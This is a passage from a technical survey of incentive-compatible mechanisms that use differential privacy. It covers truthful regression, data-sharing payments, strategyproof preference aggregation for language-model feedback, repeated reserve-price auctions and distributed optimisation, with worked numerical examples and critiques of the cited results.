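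Ligett and Roth (2012), in *Take it or Leave it*, avoid the impossibility in another way, by separating the cost of revealing whether a person took part from the cost of revealing her data. People who value their privacy very highly may still lose by taking part.

### Who should choose ε?

The researcher in Ghosh and Roth's auction buys the same ε from every seller. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah and colleagues, 2022) studies the best mechanism for a platform that can give each user a different ε. In the central setting, users trust the platform with their data and it adds noise to the result. In the local setting, each user adds noise before sending anything. This also protects users from the platform, but it makes the result much less accurate. With a million users, ε = 0.1 and Laplace noise, a count has a typical error of about 14 in the central setting and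 about 14,000 in the local one.

Organisations that pool their data might prefer to choose their own ε. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) analyse groups whose members decide whether to join and how much noise to add to their own data. Only members receive the shared estimate.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each add Laplace noise to a number between 0 and 1 and share the result, and a clinic's total loss is the variance of the shared average plus 0.004 times its own ε. A clinic that lowers its ε gains privacy only for itself but makes the average less accurate for everyone. Each clinic therefore chooses ε = 0.1, although all of them would be better off if they all chose 1. As a result, the noise in the average has a variance of 0.2 instead of 0.002. With 8,000 clinics, each chooses ε = 0.025 and the variance rises to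 0.4. A single clinic's own number has a variance of at most 0.25, so the clinics would do better not to share.

Bassily and colleagues find that groups formed this way are highly inefficient in both total welfare and accuracy. If a central designer sets one ε for everybody and members decide only whether to join, welfare and accuracy come within a constant factor of the best possible. This holds for every type of privacy cost they consider, which differ in what an attacker can observe. Most of the inefficiency therefore comes from letting members choose their own ε rather than from letting them stay out.

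## Can people be paid to give accurate data that nobody can check?

In Ghosh and Roth's auction, the hospital already held the patients' records, so patients could lie only about how much they valued their privacy. A researcher who asks people how much they drink has no records to check their answers against. If she pays everyone the same, people who would rather hide the truth have no reason to tell it.

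### Paying for agreement with other people's answers

Suppose the researcher wants to know how drinking relates to a liver enzyme. She measures each person's enzyme level with a blood test and asks how many drinks they have in a week. She assumes that the number of drinks is θ times the enzyme level, plus a personal deviation that averages zero, and she wants to estimate θ. If she is right, each person's answer carries information about θ, and so about everyone else's answers. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses this link to reward honesty.

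Paying people more the closer their answers come to a prediction based on other people's answers would give anyone unusual a reason to misreport. Suppose Ivy has an enzyme level of 1 and 9 drinks a week. Before the survey, everyone believes that θ follows a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1, and that personal deviations follow a bell curve with variance 3. Ivy's own drinking is weak evidence that θ is above 5, and by Bayes' rule her best estimate becomes 5 + (9 − 5)/4 = 6. She therefore expects other people's answers to predict 6 drinks for her, so the rule would lead her to report 6 instead of 9.

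Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, compare two predictions instead. The first, p, is the number of drinks that other people's answers predict for Ivy. The second, q, is what the researcher would predict for someone with Ivy's enzyme level if Ivy's answer were her only data. She calculates q as Ivy did, so a report of 9 gives q = 6. She then pays Ivy

a − b(p − 2pq + q²),

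where a and b are positive numbers that she chooses. This is a version of a score that Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

The expression in brackets equals (p − q)² + p − p². Ivy can't affect p, so she wants q to be as close to p as possible. She expects p to be 6, and an honest report makes q 6. If she reports 5 drinks, q is 5 and she loses b on average.

If nobody minds losing privacy, honest reporting is an exact Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and the squared error in the estimate of θ falls in proportion to 1/n. Honest reporting is best for any positive b, so the researcher can also make the payments as small as she likes.

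But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone ignores her own drinking and reports 5 times her enzyme level. Other people's answers then predict exactly 5 for Ivy, so she does best to report 5 too, and the researcher learns nothing about θ. People like Ivy earn only b/4 more on average when everyone is honest, while the other equilibrium reveals nothing about anyone's drinking.

### Truthful regression with privacy noise

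Cummings and colleagues designed their main mechanism for people who do mind. They extend earlier work by Ghosh, Ligett, Roth and Schoenebeck, who had bought answers to a single yes-or-no question in a similar way. The mechanism rests on these assumptions:

- Each person's answer is a linear function of her features (such as her enzyme level) plus an independent deviation that averages zero. A constant M limits the size of the deviations, and a constant B limits the size of θ.
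- Everyone knows the probability distributions from which θ and the deviations come.
- The features are independent draws from a uniform distribution over a ball of radius 1, though the method also works for many other distributions.
- The researcher can verify the features, for example by a physical examination, but not the answers.
- A person whose data goes into an ε-private computation loses at most cε², where c measures how much she values her privacy.
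- Her c may depend on her own data, since heavy drinkers may care more. Once she knows that data, her c tells her nothing further about other people.
- The chance that c exceeds any given level τ is at most τ^(−p), for some fixed p above 1. (This p is separate from the prediction p.)

The mechanism has four steps:

1. The researcher collects the answers and splits the people at random into two halves.
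2. She estimates θ three times, from everyone's data and from each half separately.
3. She adds random noise to all three estimates.
4. She publishes the estimate from everyone's data and pays each person privately by the formula above. She takes p from the noisy estimate for the half that the person is not in.

Each payment depends only on that person's data and the noisy estimates, so by the billboard lemma the mechanism satisfies joint differential privacy. The published estimate uses ε of the privacy budget, and the estimates from the two halves together use another ε because each person is in only one half.

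The researcher uses ridge regression in step 2 because ordinary regression doesn't limit how much one answer can change the estimate. With one feature x and answers y, the ordinary estimate is Σxy/Σx², which one answer can change enormously if nearly all the features are close to zero. Ridge regression adds a positive number γ to the denominator, so one person can change the estimate by at most (4B + 2M)/γ. This bound determines how much noise she needs.

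Ridge regression shrinks the estimate towards zero, which gives people a reason to lie. If it shrinks the prediction for Ivy by 3%, she expects p to be 5.82 instead of 6, and she does best to report 8.28 drinks instead of 9. Lying gains her only 0.03b. The noise gives her no reason to lie, because it averages zero and her expected payment depends only on the average of p.

Honesty is therefore only approximately optimal, and Cummings and colleagues prove it for people whose c is below a threshold τ. The others, a share α of the population, may report anything. Someone below the threshold can gain from lying because of the shrinkage, because of the other liars' effect on p, and because a lie may protect her privacy. Her total gain is at most

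b · (αn(4B + 2M)/γ + shrinkage)² + τε².

A larger γ reduces the effect of the other liars but increases the shrinkage.

To balance these effects, the researcher picks a number r between 0 and p/(2 + 2p), which is always below ½. She sets ε = n^(−1+r), γ = n^(1−r/2) and b = n^(−3/2). The share of possible liars and the squared error then both fall like n^(−r), the possible gain from lying like n^(−3/2+r) and the total payment like n^(−1/2+r). A larger r gives a more accurate estimate in exchange for weaker privacy and higher payments. (The published proof reaches an error of only n^(−r/2), but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality tightens one of its terms and gives the stated rate.)

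### How can the total payment fall to zero?

The researcher has to pay each person enough to make up for her lost privacy. As n grows, the estimate can depend less on each person's data, so ε can fall almost as fast as 1/n. A privacy cost of cε² then falls almost as fast as 1/n², so the sum of n such costs tends to zero. With a million people, r = ¼, one feature and B = M = 1, the mechanism pays out about seven cents in total. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the total would not tend to zero if each person also needed a fixed sum for her trouble.

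The result also depends heavily on the square in cε². If the loss were cε, as in Ghosh and Roth's model, covering it for everyone below the threshold would cost about $1,000 in the same example, and the total would grow like √n. Cummings and colleagues justify the square with the model that Chen and colleagues used for elections. In that model, the privacy loss from any one outcome is at most cε, and a lie changes the probability of each outcome only by a factor close to 1 + ε, so lying can save a person only about cε². But the payment has to cover what she loses by taking part, and this argument limits only what she saves by lying.

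The seven cents also give people very little reason to be honest. In the example, the worst possible lie lowers a person's payment by 4 billionths of a dollar and may save her c billionths of a dollar in privacy. Someone with a c above 4 may do better to lie, but the accuracy proof treats everyone with a c below about 32 as honest. The researcher can fix much of this by multiplying b by about 3,000, which raises the total to about $125. Any lie that shifts q by more than 0.1 then costs a person below the threshold more in payment than it could save her in privacy.

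The shrinkage is a bigger problem at this scale. In the example, γ is about 178,000 and Σx² is about 333,000, so the published estimate is about 35% too small even if everyone reports honestly. The researcher could correct most of this error by scaling the estimate back up, since she knows γ and the distribution of the features.

### Other kinds of answers, and more features than people

Many surveys ask for a yes-or-no answer or a count. Generalised linear models extend regression to such answers, but fitting them usually takes many rounds of calculation, which makes it harder to add the right amount of noise. Qiu, Liu and Wang (2022) use a single formula instead in *Truthful Generalized Linear Models*. They convert each answer to the scale on which the model is linear, fit an ordinary regression to the converted answers, add noise and pay people by the same rule as before.

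They state that the error tends to zero for logistic regression, which handles yes-or-no answers, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and θ = 0.5. In their model, 73% of people with a feature of 1 then say yes, as do 27% of those with −1. With a million people and a typical setting, the method converts each yes to about 2.06 and each no to −2.06. The average converted answer is 0.95 when the feature is 1 and −0.95 when it is −1, so the method estimates θ as 0.95 instead of 0.5, even if everyone is honest and the researcher adds no noise. With a trillion people, the estimate is 1.9. Converting the average answer in each group would have given 0.5. The method for counts has the same problem because it takes the logarithm of each person's count. Linear regression needs no conversion, so its results are unaffected.

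Qiu and colleagues study linear regression without assuming a fixed limit on answers or features. They first consider features with thin tails, then features with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common. Their privacy guarantee is weaker than joint differential privacy because it can fail for a small share of the datasets that might arise.

In *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression*, Zhu, Manseur and colleagues (2024) study data with more features than people, such as a million genetic markers for ten thousand patients, where only a few markers matter. With so many features, the noise that earlier mechanisms add to the final estimate would be far too large. Zhu and colleagues instead add noise to two summaries of the data, one of how the features vary with each other and one of how each feature varies with the answers. They set the small entries of the first summary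 to zero, calculate an estimate from both summaries, and then move every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, which removes most of the irrelevant ones. They also cap extreme values beforehand, so their guarantee of joint differential privacy holds for every dataset.

The table compares the linear mechanisms, each at a middle setting, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows the total payment that would be needed if privacy costs were cε², as in the first row.

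| Mechanism | Assumed privacy cost | ε | Squared error | Total payment | Total payment at cε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | cε² | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.25) | n^(−0.25) | n^(−0.25) |
| Qiu and colleagues, thin tails | cε⁴ | n^(−0.3) | n^(−0.3) | n^(−0.2) | n^(0.4) |
| Qiu and colleagues, heavy tails | cε⁹ | n^(−0.12) | n^(−0.01) | n^(−0.08) | n^(0.76) |
| Zhu and colleagues | cε³ | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.2) | n^(−0.2) | n^(0.2) |

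The later mechanisms look as good as the first because their analyses assume much lower privacy costs. At ε = 0.1, a cost of cε² is a hundredth of c, while cε⁹ is a billionth. The later mechanisms' errors contain a term of at least about 1/(nε²), so an accurate estimate requires nε² to be large. If privacy costs were cε², the total payment would also be roughly nε², so the researcher could not have both a small error and a vanishing budget. With heavy tails, a population a million times larger reduces the error by only 13%.

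The later papers also assume that high values of c are exponentially rare. The highest c among n people is then only about log n, so the researcher can afford to pay nearly everyone enough to be honest. The accuracy guarantee for the sparse mechanism holds only if the share of people who lie is below 1/n, which means everyone must be honest.

Zhu and colleagues state an error for the sparse mechanism that depends on the number of features, d, only through its logarithm. But two of their assumptions conflict when d is large. They scale the features so that each has a variance of at most about 1/d, yet they treat as constant a quantity κ that can't be larger than this variance. Since κ is in the denominator of their condition on n, the number of people, the mechanism appears to need more people than features.

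### Checking whole datasets against each other

In the regression mechanisms, each person sends one answer and the researcher verifies the rest of that person's data. Companies and hospitals that pool data send whole datasets, and paying them by quantity encourages them to invent records. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed a payment rule for this problem in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*. The rule adds no noise, needs no verified features, and covers any way of altering a dataset, including adding fake records. Like the regression mechanisms, it assumes that everyone's genuine data comes from the same distribution.

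Suppose several hospitals share blood-pressure readings. To score one hospital, the mechanism draws a reading at random from the others' data, say 130, and calculates that 60% of their remaining readings are 130 or lower. It then predicts this share from the hospital's own submission. If the prediction is 62%, the hospital's loss is 0.02², or 0.0004. A higher loss means a lower reward. The rule resembles the Cramér–von Mises test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

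In the first version, the mechanism starts from a known prior distribution and makes the best possible Bayesian prediction from whatever the hospital submits. The hospital can't improve this prediction by altering its data, so honesty is an exact equilibrium. If it adds 500 fake readings that resemble its 500 real ones, the mechanism counts them as real evidence and gives the sample too much weight. More genuine data, however, reduces the loss. For continuous data, the expected loss of an honest hospital is at most (1/6)(1/x + 1/z), where x is the number of its own readings and z is the number the mechanism compares them with. With 10,000 readings for comparison, this limit is 0.00035 for a hospital with 500 readings and 0.00018 for one with 1,000.

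Priors for text or images are hard to specify, so the second version uses the plain share of the hospital's readings at or below 130, after adding some of the other hospitals' data to its sample. Honesty is then approximately optimal, since a hospital can gain at most ¼(1/x′ + 1/z) by lying, where x′ includes the added readings. This guarantee is weak, because an honest hospital's expected loss is already at most this amount and no loss can be negative, so no lie could gain more. A rule that gave every hospital the same reward would also satisfy the guarantee.

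The experiments are therefore more informative than the guarantee. In a coin-flip simulation, Clinton and colleagues tried two ways of adding fake flips. The first version of the new rule penalised both, while each of three standard measures of the difference between samples rewarded at least one. They tested the second version on questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, where one agent doubled its submission with imitations written by a small language model. The agent's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when it had 500 genuine questions, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 when it had 2,500. In a test with 1,000 photographs of flowers and as many artificial ones, the loss rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032.

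The three standard measures also penalised the fakes in the text and image tests, so these tests don't show that the new rule is better. Clinton and colleagues tried only one kind of fabrication on each type of data, and a more careful cheat might do better.

The rule adds no noise, so a buyer gets the pooled data as the agents submitted it, but the agents get no privacy. An honest hospital with unusual patients would lose money, because the rule treats unusual data the same as false data.

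### Labellers who want to steer a language model

Some people lie about data to influence what others do with it. For example, developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A labeller with strong views could misreport her preferences to shift the model toward those views.

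*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods allow this, using an example like the following. Kay cares only about how brief the answers are, and Lou only about how warm they are. One version of the model scores ½ on both qualities, and the other scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, the first version has the higher total, 1 against ¾. If Kay claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the reported totals become ½ and ¾, so the developer chooses the second version. This raises Kay's utility from ½ to ¾ and reduces Lou's to zero. In the worst case, a single labeller can bring the average utility close to zero by exaggerating her view on a quality that nobody cares about.

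Guaranteeing exact honesty can greatly reduce utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that a method that always makes honesty a dominant strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, that is 1%, however much data is collected.

They avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, which Kay's two versions don't allow. Their algorithm estimates how much weight each labeller gives each quality and takes the median weight for each quality. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. As with the single hospital built at the median address, exaggerating can only move the median away from the labeller's own weight.

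The estimates contain errors, so honesty is only approximately optimal. With d qualities and n comparisons from each labeller, the possible gain from lying is proportional to √(d/n). It also depends on how well the labeller's comparisons cover every model she might bring about by lying, whereas the usual guarantees for this kind of training need data that cover only the best model. The proof considers labellers who answer as if they had different tastes, not those who choose which individual answers to reverse.

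The average utility falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and the coverage of the data. With 100 labellers and 10 qualities, the first term is 0.32. The second is 1 if each labeller makes 100,000 comparisons, and it takes ten million comparisons each to reduce it to 0.1. The factor k remains even when all the labellers have the same tastes. The main paper proves these results but reports no experiments.

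The first term also requires the median weight to be close to the average weight when there are many labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers give a quality a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −3. The average is −0.6, but the median is 1, so the algorithm increases a quality that harms the group overall, however many labellers there are.

### When is noise worth its cost?

The payments in the regression mechanisms fully reward honesty without noise, but adding noise requires ridge regression, which gives people a reason to lie. If respondents care only about money, the researcher gets more accurate results without noise, since the squared error then falls like 1/n instead of n^(−0.25). Noise is worth adding when people would otherwise refuse to answer or lie to hide something, provided they believe that the researcher will add it.

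Noise doesn't deter invented data either. A hospital that fabricates readings wants a larger reward for itself. Joint differential privacy doesn't limit that reward, but comparing the hospital's readings with other people's data does.

Noise is better suited to labellers, because they all share one outcome and each wants to change it. Suppose 10,000 labellers report how much they like each of 1,000 versions of a model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses a version with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1. No labeller can gain more than about 0.05 by lying, and the expected average utility is at most 0.014 below that of the best version. These bounds hold however lopsided the labellers' tastes are, and the developer doesn't have to adjust each quality independently. The impossibility result doesn't apply because it concerns mechanisms that rule out any gain from lying. With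 only 100 labellers, however, the bound on the loss in average utility is 1.4, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

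## Does the guarantee survive repeated dealings?

Advertisers bid against each other repeatedly for space on web pages, usually in second-price auctions with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the space. Sellers use past bids to learn good reserve prices, so an advertiser's bid today affects the price she will face tomorrow. Lying can therefore pay off over a series of auctions even if truthful bidding is the best strategy in each one taken alone.

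### A price that learns

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives an example in which a seller has one new copy of a good to sell each day. She sets a price in the morning, and that day's buyer gets the copy at that price if he bids at least that much. The first price is the midpoint of the possible range. Each later price is the one that would have earned the most from all past bids.

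Suppose the first price is $5, and Ann, who values each copy at $10, is the only buyer for ten days. If she bids $10 on the first day, she saves $5, but the price then rises to $10 and she saves nothing more. If she bids $5 every day, she saves $50 in all. If she bids $1 every day, she gets no copy on the first day, but the price then falls to $1 and she saves $9 on each of the other nine days, for a total of $81.

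One bid moves the price less when there are many buyers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* shows that when a bidder controls several of the past bids, the amount by which she can lower the learned price tends to zero as the total number of bids grows. But a returning bidder benefits from the lower price many times. Suppose the good is worth at most $1 and the seller draws each day's price with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.01. One false bid can then gain Ann at most about a cent on any later day. If she returns on 200 days, she can gain at most about $2 in total, while the lie costs her at most $1 today.

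If the same buyer comes every day and cares about all days equally, no pricing rule can both keep her truthful and earn nearly as much as the best fixed price. Huh and Kandasamy (2024) prove this in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* by adapting a 2013 theorem by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed. Suppose a buyer's value is either $1 every day or 50 cents every day, and the seller sets prices so that honesty is always best for the buyer. A $1 buyer who imitated a 50-cent buyer would pay at most 50 cents per purchase, so she would save at least as much as the seller earned. An honest $1 buyer must therefore save at least as much per day as the seller earns from a 50-cent buyer. Her savings and the seller's revenue from her total at most $1 per day, so the seller's daily revenues from the two types also total at most $1. The best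 fixed prices would earn $1 from one type and 50 cents from the other, so the seller loses at least 25 cents per day on at least one type, however long the seller has been learning.

### One noisy record for the whole future

Huang and colleagues therefore assume either that no buyer comes on more than τ of the T days, where τ is a small share of T, or that buyers discount the future. For example, a buyer who values each visit at 90% of the one before values all her later visits together at less than ten visits today.

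The seller considers prices between $0 and $1 in steps of α and keeps a running total of what each would have earned. She protects the totals with the binary counter that the traffic mediator used, which adds noise to the totals for blocks of days. Huang and colleagues group the bids by price range in the same way, so the noise grows only with the logarithms of the number of days and the number of prices. On most days, the seller charges the price with the highest noisy total.

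The privacy of the totals doesn't by itself limit what a liar can gain, because buyers react to prices. Ann's bid today shifts tomorrow's price, which may affect whether Bob wins and how he bids next week. So changing Ann's bid can change many entries in the record, while differential privacy compares records that differ in only one.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the noisy blocks at the end of Ann's day, when only her bid can differ. Later prices and bids depend only on these blocks and the buyers' strategies. The other buyers can't see what Ann did today, so their strategies can't depend on it. Anything computed from a private result is equally private, so a single ε covers all the later days together. Ann therefore gains at most about 2ετ over her remaining visits by lying today.

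The seller also makes large lies costly. With probability α, she ignores the totals and picks one of the possible prices at random. If Ann's bid is more than 2α away from her value, this price may fall between the two, making her miss a bargain or overpay. Such a lie costs her at least α³/2 on average. If ε is at most α³/(4τ), this loss outweighs any later gain, so every bid stays within 2α of the bidder's value. The punishing mixture for one-off decisions made exact honesty optimal, but here a buyer may still tell small lies. Small lies reduce the seller's revenue only a little, because a price 2α lower would still sell to everyone who understates by up to that much.

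The seller's regret is the difference between her revenue and that of the best fixed price in hindsight. Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, it is at most of order αT when T is at least of order τ/α⁴. For a fixed τ, this bound grows like T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the loss per sale takes sixteen times as many sales. The constants are very large. With α = 0.05 and ten visits per buyer, ε has to be about 0.000003. The proof then bounds the loss from noise at five cents per sale only after about a trillion sales, which would take at least 100 billion different buyers.

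When many bidders compete for several copies each day, Ann's bid also affects who else wins today, which may change how the others bid tomorrow. Huang and colleagues limit this effect by choosing the winners with the jointly private auction of Hsu and colleagues and showing each bidder only her own result. With n bidders and m copies per day, their method requires m to be at least of order √(τn)/α³. For α = 0.1 and τ = 10, the seller would need more copies than bidders unless at least ten million people bid every day.

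### Weaker privacy and exact honesty

Huh and Kandasamy's own method works for any decision that a planner makes repeatedly, with or without money. The planner has a list of mechanisms, each truthful if used only once. Each day she scores them on all past reports and uses the exponential mechanism to draw one with probability proportional to exp(η · total score). Online learning researchers call this rule Hedge. If daily scores lie between −1 and 1, each day's draw is differentially private with ε = 4η. All the draws together may be far less private, which is why Huh and Kandasamy call this privacy weak.

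With probability λ, the planner instead uses a mechanism in which every lie hurts the liar, such as a blind draw with binding reports. Let β be the smallest loss that a lie can cause the liar in that mechanism.

The proof assumes that everyone else is always honest and works backwards from the last round in which an agent lies. All reports after that round are honest, so the records with and without her last lie differ in a single entry. With utilities between −1 and 1, the lie then raises her utility by at most 4ε in each later round and lowers it by at least λβ in the round she tells it. If λβ is at least 4ε times the number of rounds she cares about, she does at least as well by telling the truth instead. The same argument then applies to the lie before it, and so on back to the first round.

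Huh and Kandasamy measure how far ahead an agent looks by the smaller of two numbers. One is the number of rounds in which she takes part, and the other is the weight she gives to all the remaining rounds together, relative to the current one. Let H be the largest such value for any agent at any time. For N possible mechanisms, the regret is at most

4ηT + (ln N)/η + 2λT, with λ = 16ηH/β.

With η near 1/√(HT), the regret is of order (ln N + 1/β) · √(HT). If H grows like T^h, the regret grows like T^((1+h)/2), so the loss per round tends to zero for any h below 1 but not at h = 1, which is consistent with the result about the daily buyer.

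Suppose a city moves two mobile clinics every day along the ten-kilometre road with eleven marks. There are 121 placements, and the blind draw of neighbouring marks gives β = 0.01. If residents discount by about 3% per day, H is 30. Under the formula, it takes about 180 million days to guarantee that the average trip is at most a kilometre longer than under the best fixed placement. However, the formula assumes that one report could change a day's score by its full range. The score here is an average over all residents, so with a million residents one report changes it by at most a millionth of that range. Using this smaller figure in the same proof reduces the time needed to about 8,000 days. A large population still helps, even when the same people come back every day.

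Huh and Kandasamy make honesty exactly optimal, even if everyone can see all past reports. But this holds for an agent only if the others are honest, and it requires a finite gap between possible types, because β tends to zero as types get closer together. Huang and colleagues allow any values between 0 and 1 and assume that all bidders act strategically, but each bidder must see only her own results. Their method's regret grows like T^((3+h)/4), although Huh and Kandasamy note that the same analysis would give T^((1+h)/2) for discrete values. With H = 100 and a million rounds, these rates give a regret of about 0.1 and 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

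### Learning from the other bidders

The result about the daily buyer assumes that she has no competitors. When several bidders compete, the seller can set each one's price from the others' bids, as in the auction that splits buyers into random halves. This needs no noise and works even if bidders return forever and never discount future gains.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, assume that all values are independent draws from one distribution that the seller doesn't know. They show that a common reserve price, updated from all bids, can give bidders a substantial incentive to understate their values. They instead give each bidder a personal reserve price based on the other bidders' past bids. The highest bidder wins if she bids at least her own reserve, and she pays the larger of that reserve and the second-highest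 bid.

Ann can't lower her own reserve under this rule, but she can raise Bob's by bidding too much. Suppose her past bids have pushed his reserve up to $10. Today Bob bids $9, and Ann, whose reserve is $5, bids $7. If the seller excluded Bob and sold to the highest remaining bidder, Ann would win and pay $5, so her overbidding could benefit her. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's seller instead leaves the item unsold, so Ann gains nothing from Bob's high reserve.

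Revenue per round approaches that of the best single-round auction for a seller who knows the distribution. But the method relies on bidders being similar. An advertiser with unusually high values gets a reserve that is too low, because the seller calculates it from the bids of advertisers who value the space less. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the resulting loss grows with the square of the difference between bidders, so small differences cause little loss.

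A seller can also use a bidder's own bids in a limited way. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study items that are all high-type or all low-type, with bidders whose values stay the same over time. The reserve price starts low and rises once, permanently, if any bid exceeds a threshold. A bidder who deliberately bids below the threshold keeps the reserve low only if nobody else exceeds it, so truthful bidding is approximately optimal with enough competition. In their numerical examples, revenue is up to 23% higher than with the best constant reserve. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) analyses reserve prices inspired by the exponential mechanism and derives the tradeoff between revenue and bidders' incentive to understate their values.

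### Calculations that take many steps

Agents may also influence each other repeatedly within a single calculation. Suppose the owners of 100,000 electric cars want to schedule their overnight charging to minimise the total cost of electricity. The price in each hour rises with total demand. No central computer collects the data, so each car's software repeatedly exchanges estimates with a few neighbours and adjusts its own plan. Engineers call this distributed aggregative optimisation, because each agent's cost depends on its own decision and on an average of everyone's decisions.

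An electric car owner who wants to charge after midnight can gain by claiming that her household will use little electricity before midnight and a lot afterwards. The calculation then schedules other cars to charge before midnight, which makes electricity after midnight cheaper for her.

Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, add Laplace noise to every message so that the final plans are jointly differentially private. Each step uses up some privacy, and these losses add up to the total ε. To keep the total finite over an unlimited number of steps, they make the adjustments shrink very quickly, but the calculation may then stop short of the best plan. The remaining error has a constant part and a part proportional to 1/η², where η now stands for the limit on what a liar can gain. If the adjustments shrink more slowly, the error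 can fall nearly as fast as 1/√T after T steps for convex costs, but the proof no longer limits the total ε.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation with 100,000 cars, the version of their new algorithm with slowly shrinking steps did almost as well as an older method without noise. The version with a lasting privacy guarantee ended with a clearly higher total cost. Its step sizes are 1, 0.12, 0.03 and so on, so the first step accounts for about 85% of the total of all the steps. Chen and colleagues also simulated groups of 10,000 owners misreporting their household demand. These owners saved less with the new algorithm than with the older one, and total cost rose less.

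The simulation is better evidence than the theorem. The theorem's limit on the gain from lying is

η = (L₁ + L₂L_g) · D + 2εD_f.

The first term is D, the width of the set of possible decisions, multiplied by the fastest rates at which an agent's cost can change. This term alone is at least the difference between the agent's best and worst possible costs, so the theorem would hold for any algorithm, even one without noise. Joint privacy doesn't limit how a lie changes the liar's own plan. The traffic mediator avoided this problem by suggesting a route that was nearly best for each driver, but the charging plan minimises total cost, so an owner may prefer a different plan for her own car.

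### Payments between neighbours

Two of the same researchers have since objected to this approach because the noise makes the result less accurate. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses payments in a related problem, in which agents train a shared model without a central server. In each step, an agent averages its parameters with its neighbours' and then moves them in a direction calculated from its own data, called the gradient.

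An agent can pull the model towards its own data by exaggerating its gradient. Suppose ten agents each have data with a different average and want to estimate the average of these ten averages. If one agent multiplies its gradients by 11, the estimate eventually settles halfway between the correct answer and that agent's own average. With 10,000 agents it would have to multiply them by 10,001, but the basic algorithm allows this, so a large population does not protect the result unless something also limits what each agent can contribute.

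In Chen and Wang's mechanism, each pair of neighbours compares how abruptly their parameters have changed, using

‖θ(t+1) − 2θ(t) + θ(t−1)‖²,

where θ(t) is an agent's parameters at step t. The agent with the larger number pays the other an amount proportional to the difference. Both agents have all the figures, so each can check the payment, and no outside money is needed.

Chen and Wang prove that an agent's total gain from lying stays finite over an unlimited number of steps, and that the model still converges to the exact optimum. For strongly convex problems, the squared error falls like T^(−v), where the designer can choose v between ½ and ⅔. For other convex problems, the average shortfall falls like T^(−(1−v)), which is slower than 1/√T but faster than 1/T^(1/3). Adding noise with a lasting privacy guarantee left a constant error in the charging problem. Chen and Wang also report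 that the payments worked in tests on recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

The payment scheme requires agents to be able to pay each other. An honest agent with noisy data may have to pay because its parameters change abruptly, although expected payments tend to zero over time. The proofs cover only agents who exaggerate their gradients or add noise to them. An agent that shrinks its gradients contributes less and may be paid for doing so. Chen and Wang acknowledge that a saboteur could do this, but argue that a self-interested agent would not, because its own model would get worse.

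## How large must the population be, and what breaks the guarantee?

A designer needs an ε small enough to keep agents honest and large enough to keep the results accurate, which is possible only with a large population. The size required depends on how many reports one agent controls and how much she has at stake, so even a market with millions of agents can be too small.

### Balancing the gain and the loss

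Suppose a designer uses the exponential mechanism to choose one of |O| outcomes, scored by the average utility of n agents on a scale from 0 to 1. One report changes a score by at most 1/n. By the mechanism's general accuracy bound, honest reports then lead, with probability at least 1 − β, to an outcome that falls short of the best by no more than

2 ln(|O|/β) / (εn).

A liar gains at most about ε. The two limits are equal when

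ε = √(2 ln(|O|/β) / n),

and this choice also minimises their sum. Both limits then shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many agents.

With 100 outcomes and a 5% chance of failure, 2 ln(|O|/β) is about 15.2. To keep both the gain and the loss below 1%, the designer needs ε = 0.01 and about 152,000 agents. A village of 1,000 can only lower both limits to 12%, while a country of 100 million can reach 0.04%. The designer can accept a larger loss in return for a smaller gain, because the product of the two limits is always 15.2/n. About 30,000 agents are enough for a 1% limit on the gain and a 5% limit on the loss. The number of outcomes matters much less, since increasing it from 100 to a million raises the required number of agents only from 152,000 to 336,000.

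These figures are conservative because a liar can gain only about ε/2. Setting ε = 0.02 therefore keeps the gain below 1%, and 76,000 agents are enough, or 46,000 if the designer cares only about the average loss. Making honesty strictly best by mixing a private draw with a blind draw requires far more agents. With 100 outcomes, guaranteeing a 1% loss takes at least 74 million, unless a few of the outcomes are enough to expose every lie.

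### How close can a vote be?

A 1% limit on the loss doesn't ensure that the best outcome wins. If two parks would please a town almost equally, the mechanism may pick the slightly worse one, which does little harm. But in an election, people usually want the right winner even when the race is close.

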